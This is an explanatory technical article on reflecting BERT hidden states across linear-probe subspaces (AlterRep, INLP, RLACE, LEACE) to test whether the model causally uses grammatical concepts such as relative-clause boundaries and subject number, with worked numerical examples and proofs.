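# Reflecting representations across linear probe subspaces to generate counterfactuals

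## What a reflected representation is meant to show

A neural language model converts each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. These numbers can carry grammatical information, such as whether a noun is singular or whether a verb is outside a subordinate clause. Reflection tests whether the model uses this information when it predicts a word. A researcher finds the directions that separate the two values of a concept, moves the representation to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary between them, and lets the model finish its computation. If the output changes in the way the opposite value would require, the information had a causal role in the prediction.

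Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known version of this method, AlterRep, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. It builds on two earlier papers. In April 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues published *Null It Out*, which introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a procedure that finds the directions along which a linear classifier can detect a concept and removes them. They wanted to improve fairness by removing gender from word vectors and from the inputs of classifiers. Two months later, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021) used the same removal in *Amnesic Probing* to test what information a model uses. AlterRep uses the same directions to reverse the concept instead of deleting it.

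### Hidden states and how to replace one

Most of the experiments use BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector that combines its identity with its position. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every token, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from the other tokens on both sides. The base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, written h.

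BERT is called a masked language model because it was trained to fill gaps in text. Its designers picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a placeholder, MASK, and trained the network to recover the originals. To fill a gap, the network uses the last layer's hidden state at the MASK position to compute a score for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000, then converts the scores into probabilities.

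A researcher can run BERT up to layer 6, overwrite the hidden state at the MASK position with another vector of 768 numbers, and let layers 7 to 12 run as usual. The words, the network's weights and all other hidden states at layer 6 stay the same, so any change in the final probabilities comes from the overwritten vector. Part of the effect may pass through the other tokens, since attention lets the edited state influence their hidden states from layer 7 onwards. In the AlterRep experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues edit one layer at a time.

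### Agreement across a relative clause

The edit requires a behaviour in which grammar determines the right answer, such as English subject-verb agreement. A present-tense verb with a third-person subject agrees with that subject in number, as in *the key is on the table* and *the keys are on the table*. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this rule to test neural networks because any number of words can separate the subject from the verb. In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural even though the nearest noun before it, *cabinet*, is singular. *Cabinet* is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject and can cause errors in the verb's form. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) credits the term to Bock and Miller (1991).

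Attractors matter because in most ordinary text it is easy to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues estimated that the sequence of nouns before the verb is enough to do this in about 95% of cases in Wikipedia, with no grasp of sentence structure. Only the remaining cases can distinguish a network that tracks the subject from one that follows a rule of thumb.

Relative clauses produce some of the hardest cases. A relative clause is a subordinate clause that modifies a noun, as *that the officers love* does in this sentence:

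*The skater that the officers love MASK happy.*

*Officers* is the subject of *love*, inside the clause. The gap comes after the clause has ended, so the missing verb belongs to *skater* and should be *is*. The nearby words suggest a plural verb, because *officers* is plural, it is the most recent subject, and its verb *love* is plural too. English also allows the speaker to drop *that*, the word that marks the start of the clause. On sentences with one attractor, recurrent networks from 2016 that were trained directly to predict the verb's number made errors 3.2% of the time without a relative clause, 9.9% with one, and 25% with one that lacked its opening word. That type of network is long out of date, but the sentences are still a demanding test.

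To predict *is* from the grammar, a network must represent that *skater* is singular and that the gap lies outside the relative clause. Either fact can be the concept to reflect. AlterRep's experiments target the clause boundary, and a later study by Hao and Linzen targets grammatical number.

### Probes, projections and nullspaces

Researchers have to find a concept before they can reverse it, and they usually do so with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept's value from hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the word "probe" to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers to see how well they could read task-relevant information from each one.

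Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, so that each one is a dot on a sheet of paper. Dots for singular subjects lie mostly towards the upper right, and dots for plural subjects towards the lower left. Training the probe means finding a straight line that separates the two groups. The probe stores this line as a weight vector w, an arrow at right angles to the line that points to the singular side. To classify a dot h, the probe multiplies the matching coordinates of w and h and adds the products, which gives w·h. The result is positive for dots on the singular side, negative for dots on the plural side, and zero on the line. In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in higher dimensions a separating hyperplane.

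If w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the probe predicts "singular". Orthogonal projection drops a perpendicular from the point h to the line along w. The perpendicular meets the line at 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the only part of h that affects the probe's output. Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no effect on the output because its dot product with w is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

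In this two-dimensional example, the line along the arrow is the concept subspace. The perpendicular line through the origin is the nullspace, the set of all points where w·h is zero, and it is also the probe's boundary. One direction is rarely enough in a real network, because a new probe can often still predict the concept after INLP removes the first direction. INLP therefore collects m mutually perpendicular directions, which span an m-dimensional concept subspace. AlterRep's main experiments use m = 8, which leaves a 760-dimensional nullspace in BERT-base.

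Deletion removes (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which lies on the boundary. Reflection also keeps (0.8, −0.6) but adds the other part back with its sign reversed, which gives (−0.4, −2.2). This point is as far from the boundary on the plural side as the original was on the singular side, and its nullspace component is the same.

### Information that is present but idle

A linear probe can predict subject number from a hidden state even if the network does not use that information. The researcher trains the probe separately from the network, so the later layers may not compute anything along the probe's direction w. A probe can even succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason, in which the probe has to learn labels assigned to word types at random. If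 a probe does well on these tasks, its accuracy is not evidence about grammar. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent either, since the hidden state may encode it in a form that no linear classifier can recover.

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues first checked that a linear probe could predict a property from BERT's last layer, then deleted the property with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. A drop in accuracy could come from general damage to the vectors, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they added the correct labels for the property to the edited vectors and retrained the output step. They reasoned that if accuracy returned, losing the property was enough to explain the drop. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which was high because the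 input in this setting included the word itself.

| Property deleted | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (majority guess) | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
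| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the last two rows, a probe finds the start or end of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from deletion, though with so few data points only a very strong correlation would show up. The finding applies only to the last layer with the word visible. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, and that information mattered most in the middle layers.

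More recent work finds the same gap between what probes can decode and what networks use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the corresponding directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy by 97 points. The depth directions may not be entirely idle, though, because other interventions in the paper suggested that the attention mechanism uses them when finding the opener. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some final-layer hidden states that did not affect the answer, while some middle-layer states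 changed the answer even though probes could read little from them.

### Why reverse what one could delete

Deleting many dimensions can harm a network's predictions whatever those dimensions encode. The first row of the table hints at this problem. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions to erase dependency labels, and random deletion on that scale was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, random deletion did more harm than INLP, so the results don't show that the network used the property. The researchers then tried two methods that remove fewer dimensions. Deleting 41 directions for dependency labels lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% with one method and to 86.8% with the other, while random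 deletions of the same size had almost no effect. So dependency labels do matter to BERT, but most of the drop in the original experiment came from removing other information along with them.

Better removal helps, but the result that deletion predicts can still have other causes. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, explain this with the choice between *is* and *are*. Suppose that half the test sentences have singular subjects and half plural, and that BERT is almost always right. Deleting subject number should lower accuracy towards 50%, but so would ruining the hidden state or making the network choose *is* for every sentence. If subject number is reversed instead, accuracy should fall towards 0%, which damage cannot easily cause. To be wrong nearly every time, the network has to produce *are* for singular subjects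 and *is* for plural ones, which requires reliable information about each subject's number.

Reversing the clause boundary gives an equally specific prediction. If the hidden state at the gap in the skater sentence is changed to encode a position inside the relative clause, the verb should agree with *officers*, so *are* should gain probability at the expense of *is*. The same edit should have no effect on *The skater that the officer loves MASK happy*, where both nouns are singular. Deleting the boundary would leave open which noun governs the verb, so there would be no grammatical basis for a prediction.

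Reflection, the sharper test, requires a concept with two values; a set of 41 dependency labels, for example, has no opposite. It also assumes, as Hao and Linzen state, that if certain coordinates encode one grammatical number, the same coordinates with their signs flipped encode the other. If the verb changes number as predicted, that is strong evidence that the network uses the concept, but no change is weaker evidence against use, because the network may store the concept in a form the probes missed.

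Ravfogel and colleagues call the vectors that AlterRep produces "counterfactual", a term they take from work on counterfactual examples in machine learning, where it means an altered version of an item that differs from the original in only one respect. For the skater sentence, that would be a hidden state with the opposite clause boundary and everything else intact. They add that their method only approximates this. Ravfogel later adopted the stricter meaning used in the theory of causation. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for what a model would have written in one particular instance, with the same random draws, if the change had been in place. They class edits to hidden states as interventions.

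## How the concept subspace is found

Reflection reverses the part of a hidden state that lies in the concept subspace. The edited state therefore keeps some of the concept's old value if the subspace misses part of the concept, and the edit also reverses any unrelated directions the subspace includes. AlterRep gets its subspace from INLP, which often needs many directions to hide a concept from linear probes. Two later methods, RLACE and LEACE, can often hide a two-valued concept by removing a single direction.

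### Training one probe after another

INLP starts from a set of hidden states with a label for each, such as "inside a relative clause" or "outside it". For a concept with two values, every round has the same steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.
2. Divide the probe's weight vector by its length, which gives a direction w of length one.
3. Replace every hidden state h with h − (w·h)w, its projection onto the probe's nullspace.

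In matrix form, step 3 multiplies h by P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The next round trains a new probe on the projected hidden states, so it can't use the old direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the loop until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For AlterRep, they stop after m = 8 rounds, even if another probe could still detect the concept.

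Four invented hidden states, each with two numbers, illustrate the procedure. Suppose the probe is fit by least squares, so its outputs are as close as possible to 1 for singular and −1 for plural. In the first round, the weights (0.12, 0.16) meet these targets exactly. Dividing them by their length, 0.2, gives w₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The second round gives w₂ = (0.8, −0.6).

| Hidden state | Number | w₁·h | After round 1 | w₂·h | After round 2 |
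|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | singular | 5 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (11, −2) | singular | 5 | (8, −6) | 10 | (0, 0) |
| (−7, −1) | plural | −5 | (−4, 3) | −5 | (0, 0) |
| (−11, 2) | plural | −5 | (−8, 6) | −10 | (0, 0) |

The first probe classifies all four points correctly. Projecting out its direction subtracts (3, 4) from the singular points and adds (3, 4) to the plural ones, which puts all four on one line through the origin. The singular points are still at one end of that line and the plural points at the other, so the second probe also classifies every point correctly. The second projection removes the one remaining dimension, which merges the two groups at the origin.

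AlterRep's probes are support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that separate the two groups with the widest possible gap. On these points, the first SVM would find the direction of (7, 1), and INLP would still need a second round.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each projection changes the distance between two hidden states by no more than the difference between their components along w. For example, the two singular points have the same component along w₁, so they are 5 apart both before and after the first projection. Multiplying the projection matrices together over many rounds would build up rounding errors, so the published code stores all the directions found so far and recomputes their shared nullspace in each round.

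### Why the directions are perpendicular

In the example, w₁·w₂ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the two directions are at right angles. This follows from training by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on some examples. A linear probe's error on an example depends on the weights only through the product w·h, so each step adds multiples of those examples' h vectors to the weights. After the first round, every h in the training data is perpendicular to w₁, and so is any sum of their multiples. Weights that start at zero therefore stay perpendicular to w₁ throughout training. The same argument applies to every later round.

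Ravfogel and colleagues state the result for a convex loss, an error function without false minima, and for stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero. The starting point matters because random initial weights could include a component along w₁, and training would never correct it, since the projected examples have no component in that direction. In the example, adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the second probe leaves its outputs on the projected points unchanged. A penalty on large weights, which standard SVMs include, also removes any such component at the minimum, because the component increases the penalty without reducing the error.

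Deletion does not require the probe directions to be perpendicular, because the code can compute the shared nullspace of any set of directions. AlterRep does require it, since flipping a hidden state's component along one direction would otherwise affect the output of the other probes. Ravfogel and colleagues use this fact in their proof that the method puts a hidden state on the wanted side of every probe. If the directions are not perpendicular, a researcher can subtract from each new direction its overlap with the earlier ones. This does not change the new probe's predictions on its training data, because that data has no component along the earlier directions.

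### How many directions to collect

Early INLP directions tend to relate clearly to the concept, while later ones can be hard to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with short biographies from the web, which they represented as sums of word vectors. They trained INLP probes to predict each person's gender, then looked for the words whose vectors lay closest to each direction. The first direction had *his*, *he* and *himself* at one end and *herself* and *she* at the other. The fourth had *he*, *Gordon*, *wind* and *charge* at one end and *hers*, *recipe* and *cookbooks* at the other. The tenth had the numbers 82, 92 and 91 at one end and *ASP.NET*, *committer* and *Twilight* at the other. The researchers could not tell whether such directions reflect subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or are just noise.

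Stopping early also has a drawback, because people are poor at guessing where a concept is encoded. In another experiment, the same team labelled common English words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to their vectors in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between *she* and *he*, lowered the accuracy to 80.7%, whereas ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%.

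Ravfogel and colleagues describe the choice of m as a trade-off between exhaustivity and selectivity. If m is too small, the nullspace may still contain much of the concept, in which case a reflected hidden state would carry both values of the concept at once. A larger m can make the edit reverse features that only happen to correlate with the concept in the training data. On BERT-base, 768 rounds would return the whole space, and full reflection would multiply the hidden state by −1. Ravfogel and colleagues tested values other than 8 but give no rule for choosing the best one.

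### Finding the subspace by adversarial erasure

INLP chooses each direction because it predicts the concept well, and any loss of information is a by-product. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, make the loss of information the target. Their method, RLACE, fixes the number of dimensions to remove and looks for the projection that leaves even the best linear probe with the highest possible error. With the probe's weights written w, the labels yₙ and the error function ℓ, the problem is:

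min over w, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, w·Phₙ)

P can be any orthogonal projection that removes exactly m dimensions. The optimisation is a minimax game because it adjusts w to lower the total error and P to raise it.

Projections are awkward to optimise because averaging two of them does not give a gradual path from one to the other. A projection scales each of its own axes by a factor, called an eigenvalue, of either 1, which keeps that direction whole, or 0, which removes it. Averaging a projection that removes the horizontal axis with one that removes the vertical axis gives a matrix that halves both coordinates. Its eigenvalues are both 0.5, so it is not a projection. RLACE therefore searches the convex hull of the projections, known as the Fantope, which includes all such averages. It contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions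 kept.

The algorithm alternates between gradient steps that improve the probe, with P fixed, and gradient steps on P that make the probe worse, with the probe fixed. A step on P usually moves it outside the Fantope. The algorithm brings P back by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and then clipping them to between 0 and 1, with the shift chosen so that the clipped eigenvalues have the required sum. When training ends, P may still be a blend of projections, so the algorithm computes P's eigenvectors and builds a single projection that removes the m with the smallest eigenvalues and keeps the rest. The m removed eigenvectors span the concept subspace.

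This alternation is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and in the experiments the error did not converge smoothly. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore froze P at intervals and trained a new probe to completion on the projected data. They report that they always found a P for which the new probe did no better than guessing, and they kept that P.

Their results showed that INLP can remove many unnecessary directions. On GloVe vectors, removing a single RLACE direction reduced gender classification accuracy from 100% to almost 50%, while INLP had not reduced it to chance after removing 20 directions. In a second test, they compressed a standard BERT model's vectors for web biographies to 300 numbers each and trained linear classifiers on them to predict each person's gender and profession. Guessing the most common label would be right 53.5% of the time for gender and 30% for profession.

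| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Both methods can hide gender from a linear classifier, but INLP had to remove a third of the dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by seven points, while RLACE removed one direction and barely changed profession accuracy. The many directions INLP removes are therefore weak evidence that a network spreads a concept over many dimensions. This result covers only gender in the last layer of one model, so one direction may not be enough for a grammatical concept in a middle layer.

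### Why the best classifier is not the best direction to remove

The four points from the first example also show why one direction can succeed where INLP needs two. The singular points average (9, −0.5) and the plural points (−9, 0.5), so the averages differ by (18, −1). Projecting out this direction sends the singular point (7, 1) and the plural point (−11, 2) to the same place, at about (0.08, 1.38). The other two points also merge, at about (−0.08, −1.38). Each place holds one singular and one plural point, so no classifier could tell them apart.

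The first INLP direction, w₁, was a perfect classifier, but projecting it out did much less to hide the concept. The two points within each group differ by (4, −3), and w₁ is perpendicular to that difference, so it gave both singular points the same output. A good probe doesn't respond to variation within a group. But the group averages also differ along the direction perpendicular to w₁, so they are still 15 apart after the first projection, compared with about 18 before it.

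For least-squares probes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the hidden states and the labels. With two labels, it points along the difference between the group averages. The direction of INLP's first probe is this covariance multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that records how the coordinates vary together, so it usually points in a different direction. They found no such formula for logistic regression, the usual method for classification, and their evidence for that case is the experiments above.

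In a comment on the LessWrong post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel explains that the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal. The proof works for aims such as removing as much variance or correlation as possible, because the direction that captures the most of either is also the best one to remove, but it fails for classification. Ravfogel adds that INLP has to remove many dimensions even to hide a concept in its own training set, so overfitting does not explain why it needs so many.

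The post reports a similar gap in the text generator GPT-2. Its author trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using hidden states from about halfway through the 48-layer network. Removing the classifier's direction lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% and barely changed the text that GPT-2 wrote. Removing an RLACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote *she* where *he* would fit better. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 would mean they were the same. After correcting an error in the first analysis, the author concluded that the classifier's direction separated the groups cleanly but by a small distance, while RLACE's direction separated them by a large distance. The invented points show the same pattern, since the groups lie at 5 and −5 along w₁ but 7 to 11 units from zero along the difference between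 their averages.

Ravfogel also accepts the criticism that both methods find directions that correlate with the labels but may not generate the concept. Theorists have constructed cases in which the INLP subspace differs substantially from the subspace that does.

### Class averages and LEACE

A linear probe may exploit the difference between group averages, which a researcher can compute directly without training anything. Mean projection, one of two alternatives to INLP that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested in 2025, computes this difference and removes the directions in which the averages differ. A two-valued concept has only one such direction.

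The other alternative was LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which aims to make the two groups' average hidden states equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. As *Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?* explains, logistic regression cannot separate two groups better than chance if they have the same average. LEACE has an exact formula, so it is orders of magnitude faster than INLP and RLACE, which rely on gradient-based training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses a version of LEACE to measure how much removing one concept weakens another.

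EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a simpler variant for when the label of every hidden state is known. With two equally common labels, it shifts each group towards the other by half the difference between their averages. In the example, it subtracts (9, −0.5) from each singular point and adds it to each plural point, so both groups end up on the same two points, (−2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5).

Ordinary LEACE does not use the label. For a two-valued concept, its formula uses the least-squares probe to measure how far a hidden state lies towards one value, then moves the state along the difference between the averages, so it reads the concept along one direction and changes it along another. On the four points it gives the same result as the oracle version, because the probe there is perfect. Moving twice as far would carry the singular point (7, 1) to (−11, 2), which is one of the plural points.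 Reflection across w₁ alone would carry it to (1, −7), far from both plural points. This example shows that a good direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it, though the four points are invented and are not evidence about BERT.

All of these methods are linear, so they can leave nonlinear traces of a concept in place. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could identify gender only at chance, but a small neural network still identified it with 85% accuracy. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that a nonlinear classifier could recover gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They built a nonlinear version of RLACE, but it blocked only classifiers of the same type as the one it had trained against. Since reflection leaves the nullspace unchanged, a reflected hidden state may also keep nonlinear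 traces of the concept's original value, which later layers might be able to read.

### What reflection needs from the subspace

Full reflection can use a subspace from INLP, RLACE or mean projection. If P is the projection that removes the subspace from a hidden state h, the edit keeps Ph and reverses (I − P)h. At magnitude α, the edited vector is Ph − α(I − P)h, which for a given h depends only on P and α.

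Targeted reflection, the version in AlterRep, also requires a set of axes, each with a sign, to identify which components lie on the wrong side. INLP supplies these because each of its directions is the weight vector of a trained probe. RLACE also returns m vectors, but they are not probes, and rotating them within the subspace gives another set that describes the same P. This hardly matters when m = 1, because there is only one axis and comparing the averages of the two groups shows which end belongs to which value.

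With m = 2, the result of targeted reflection can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose that within the subspace the unwanted value averages (2, 1), the wanted value averages (−2, −1), and the hidden state to edit has the component (3, −1). On the original axes, only the 3 lies on the unwanted side, so targeted reflection gives (−3, −1). After a 45-degree rotation, the axes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The average for the unwanted value is positive on both new axes, and so is the component to edit, at about 1.4 and 2.8. Targeted reflection therefore flips both, which gives (−3, 1) in the original coordinates. Full reflection gives (−3, 1) with any choice of axes.

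To combine RLACE with targeted reflection, a researcher could run INLP inside the RLACE subspace to obtain axes with signs. But INLP's axes are not uniquely correct either. On the four points above, least squares and an SVM would start from different directions, so the outcome of a targeted reflection depends partly on the type of probe.

*A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* tests reflection across an RLACE subspace in an informal trial with a single direction. GPT-2 wrote three continuations of an opening about someone called Ezra. Without any edit, all three used *he*. When the component along the RLACE direction was set to its median value, which is a form of deletion, two did. When the component was swapped to the other side of the median, none did. This is consistent with reversal having a stronger effect than deletion, but three continuations of one prompt are too few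 to establish that.

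## The reflection rule and what can be proved about it

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that AlterRep moves a hidden state to the desired side of every probe that INLP trained. The proof assumes that the probe directions are perpendicular to each other and that the probe boundaries pass through the origin. It does not cover other probes or the layers that process the edited vector.

### Splitting the hidden state

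AlterRep uses INLP's m perpendicular directions, w₁ to wₘ, to write the hidden state h as a sum:

h = Ph + (w₁·h)w₁ + … + (wₘ·h)wₘ

Ph is the nullspace component, as before. The number wᵢ·h is both the coordinate of h along wᵢ and the output of the probe with those weights. For relative clauses, a positive output means "inside" and a negative one means "outside".

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the first two axes span the concept subspace. For the invented state h = (3, −1, 2), the first probe outputs 3, which predicts "inside", and the second outputs −1, which predicts "outside". The third number is the nullspace component, so it remains 2 after every edit.

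### Targeted reflection

AlterRep makes two versions of each hidden state, whatever its original value. The negative version, h⁻, should encode "outside", and the positive version, h⁺, should encode "inside". Ravfogel and colleagues define them as follows, where sᵢ is 1 if wᵢ·h is zero or more and 0 if it is negative:

h⁻ = Ph + α Σᵢ (−1)^(sᵢ) (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

h⁺ = Ph + α Σᵢ (−1)^(1 − sᵢ) (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

The powers of −1 only set the sign of each term. In h⁻, a positive coordinate has an exponent of 1, which reverses it, and a negative coordinate has an exponent of 0, which leaves its sign alone. In h⁺ the exponents are the other way round. All the new coordinates therefore have the same sign, so absolute values give a shorter form of the same equations:

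h⁻ = Ph − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁺ = Ph + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

With α = 1, the negative version of (3, −1, 2) is (−3, −1, 2), because only the 3 was on the wrong side. The positive version is (3, 1, 2), because only the −1 was on the wrong side. With α = 4, the value in AlterRep's main experiments, the negative version is (−12, −4, 2). An α above 1 therefore enlarges coordinates that were already on the wanted side, such as the −1 that became −4, as well as those that were on the wrong side.

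Taking absolute values also discards information. At α = 1, the hidden states (3, −1, 2) and (3, 1, 2) have the same negative version, so the edited vector could have come from either. If the sign of the second coordinate also carried information about something else, the edit would erase that information.

### Full reflection

Hao and Linzen carry out full reflection by subtracting a multiple of the whole subspace component:

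h̃ = h − (1 + α) Σᵢ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ = Ph − α Σᵢ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

In their paper, α is the whole multiplier, written 1 + α in this formula. Setting their α to 1 therefore deletes the component, 2 gives its exact mirror image, and 5 gives the same magnitude as AlterRep's α of 4.

The three edits change h = (3, −1, 2) as follows:

| Edit | α = 0 (deletion) | α = 1 (mirror image) | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, negative ("outside") | (0, 0, 2) | (−3, −1, 2) | (−12, −4, 2) |
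| Targeted, positive ("inside") | (0, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (12, 4, 2) |
| Full | (0, 0, 2) | (−3, 1, 2) | (−12, 4, 2) |

Full reflection has no target value. It should turn singular into plural and plural into singular, which is all Hao and Linzen's test requires. AlterRep needs a target because its experiments push the same hidden state towards the correct value in one condition and the incorrect value in another.

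Unlike targeted reflection, full reflection loses no information. At α = 1 it preserves the distance between any two hidden states, and a second reflection restores the originals. A new probe trained on the reflected vectors could predict the original labels as accurately as before, with its weights reversed in the concept subspace. Researchers therefore have to judge the edit with probes trained on unedited hidden states.

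### When the coordinates disagree

The two rules give the same result when every coordinate lies on the unwanted side. If the wanted value is "outside", both turn (3, 1, 2) into (−3, −1, 2). They differ on (3, −1, 2) because the two probes make different predictions there. The targeted edit makes both probes predict "outside", whereas full reflection reverses each prediction, so they still differ.

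Such disagreements are likely to be common with eight directions. If each of eight probes were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would all be right for only 43% of hidden states. Ravfogel and colleagues also expect later INLP probes to be less accurate than the first.

The better rule depends on how the network combines the coordinates. Suppose a later layer adds up the first two coordinates of h with certain weights, and treats a positive total as "inside". At α = 1, the totals for three invented pairs of weights are:

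| Weights on the two coordinates | Original total | After targeted negative reflection | After full reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 1 and −4 | 7 | 1 | −7 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −7 | 1 |

In the first row, both edits work, and the targeted one has a larger effect. In the second row, the layer uses the second coordinate in the opposite way to the probe, so targeted reflection fails to make the total negative. Full reflection succeeds because it flips the sign of any weighted sum of the coordinates. In the third row, the original total already means "outside". Targeted reflection moves it further in that direction, while full reflection changes it to "inside".

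Because the two teams edited different concepts, their results do not establish which rule works better.

### The proof for the original probes

For targeted reflection, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all m probes assign h⁻ to the negative class and h⁺ to the positive class. The argument for h⁻ takes four steps, with wⱼ as the weight vector of any one of the probes:

1. Multiplying wⱼ by the formula for h⁻ gives wⱼ·h⁻ = wⱼ·Ph − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| (wⱼ·wᵢ).
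2. The first term, wⱼ·Ph, is zero because Ph lies in the nullspace.
3. In the sum, every term with i different from j is zero because the directions are perpendicular.
4. In the remaining term, wⱼ·wⱼ is 1 because wⱼ has length one, so the output is −α|wⱼ·h|.

This is negative whenever α is positive and the original output is not zero. The same steps give an output of α|wⱼ·h| for h⁺. Ravfogel and colleagues treat positive and negative original outputs separately, but the reasoning is the same.

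An output of exactly zero stays at zero, which is unlikely to matter in practice. Outputs close to zero are a bigger concern. Ravfogel and colleagues want the probes to classify the edited vector "with high confidence", but the proof guarantees only which side of the boundary the vector falls on. For example, a coordinate of 0.01 becomes −0.01 at α = 1 and −0.04 at α = 4, so the edited vector may still be almost on the boundary.

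Full reflection instead guarantees that every probe's prediction is reversed, including the wrong ones, because each probe's output becomes −α(wⱼ·h). If a probe misclassified the original hidden state, the reflected state will be on the wrong side of that probe for the new value.

### If the directions are not perpendicular

The third step of the proof fails if two directions overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the invented hidden state is (1, 7). The probe outputs are 1 and 5, so both predict "inside". Applying the formula for h⁻ with α = 1 gives:

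−1 × (1, 0) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2, −4)

The first probe outputs 2 on this vector, so it still predicts "inside", by a larger margin than before. The example is extreme, since two probes for the same concept would rarely point so far apart, and INLP's directions are normally perpendicular.

Full reflection does not need perpendicular directions as long as the researcher computes the projection onto the subspace correctly. In the example, full reflection gives (−1, −7), which reverses both outputs. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, handles overlapping directions with a pseudoinverse, a matrix operation that gives the correct projection for any set of directions. The study replaces the subspace component with one from another input instead of reflecting it, but the same projection would work for full reflection. Targeted reflection would still need perpendicular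 axes, or some other way to set each probe's output separately.

### New probes and later layers

The proof applies to the m probes that define the edit, so it checks that the method works as intended. A new probe trained on the same unedited data may use information in the nullspace. If its weights are (1, 1, 3), its output on h = (3, −1, 2) is 3 − 1 + 6 = 8, which means "inside". On the negative version at α = 1, its output is −3 − 1 + 6 = 2, so it still predicts "inside" although both original probes predict "outside".

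At α = 4 the output is −12 − 4 + 6 = −10, and the new probe also predicts "outside". A large magnitude can therefore outweigh traces of the original value that remain in the nullspace. It may also produce a vector unlike any the network normally computes.

The network's later layers are not linear probes, so the proof does not establish how they will respond to the edited vector. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that these layers may transform the vector in ways that a linear analysis cannot capture, which is another reason to be cautious about negative results.

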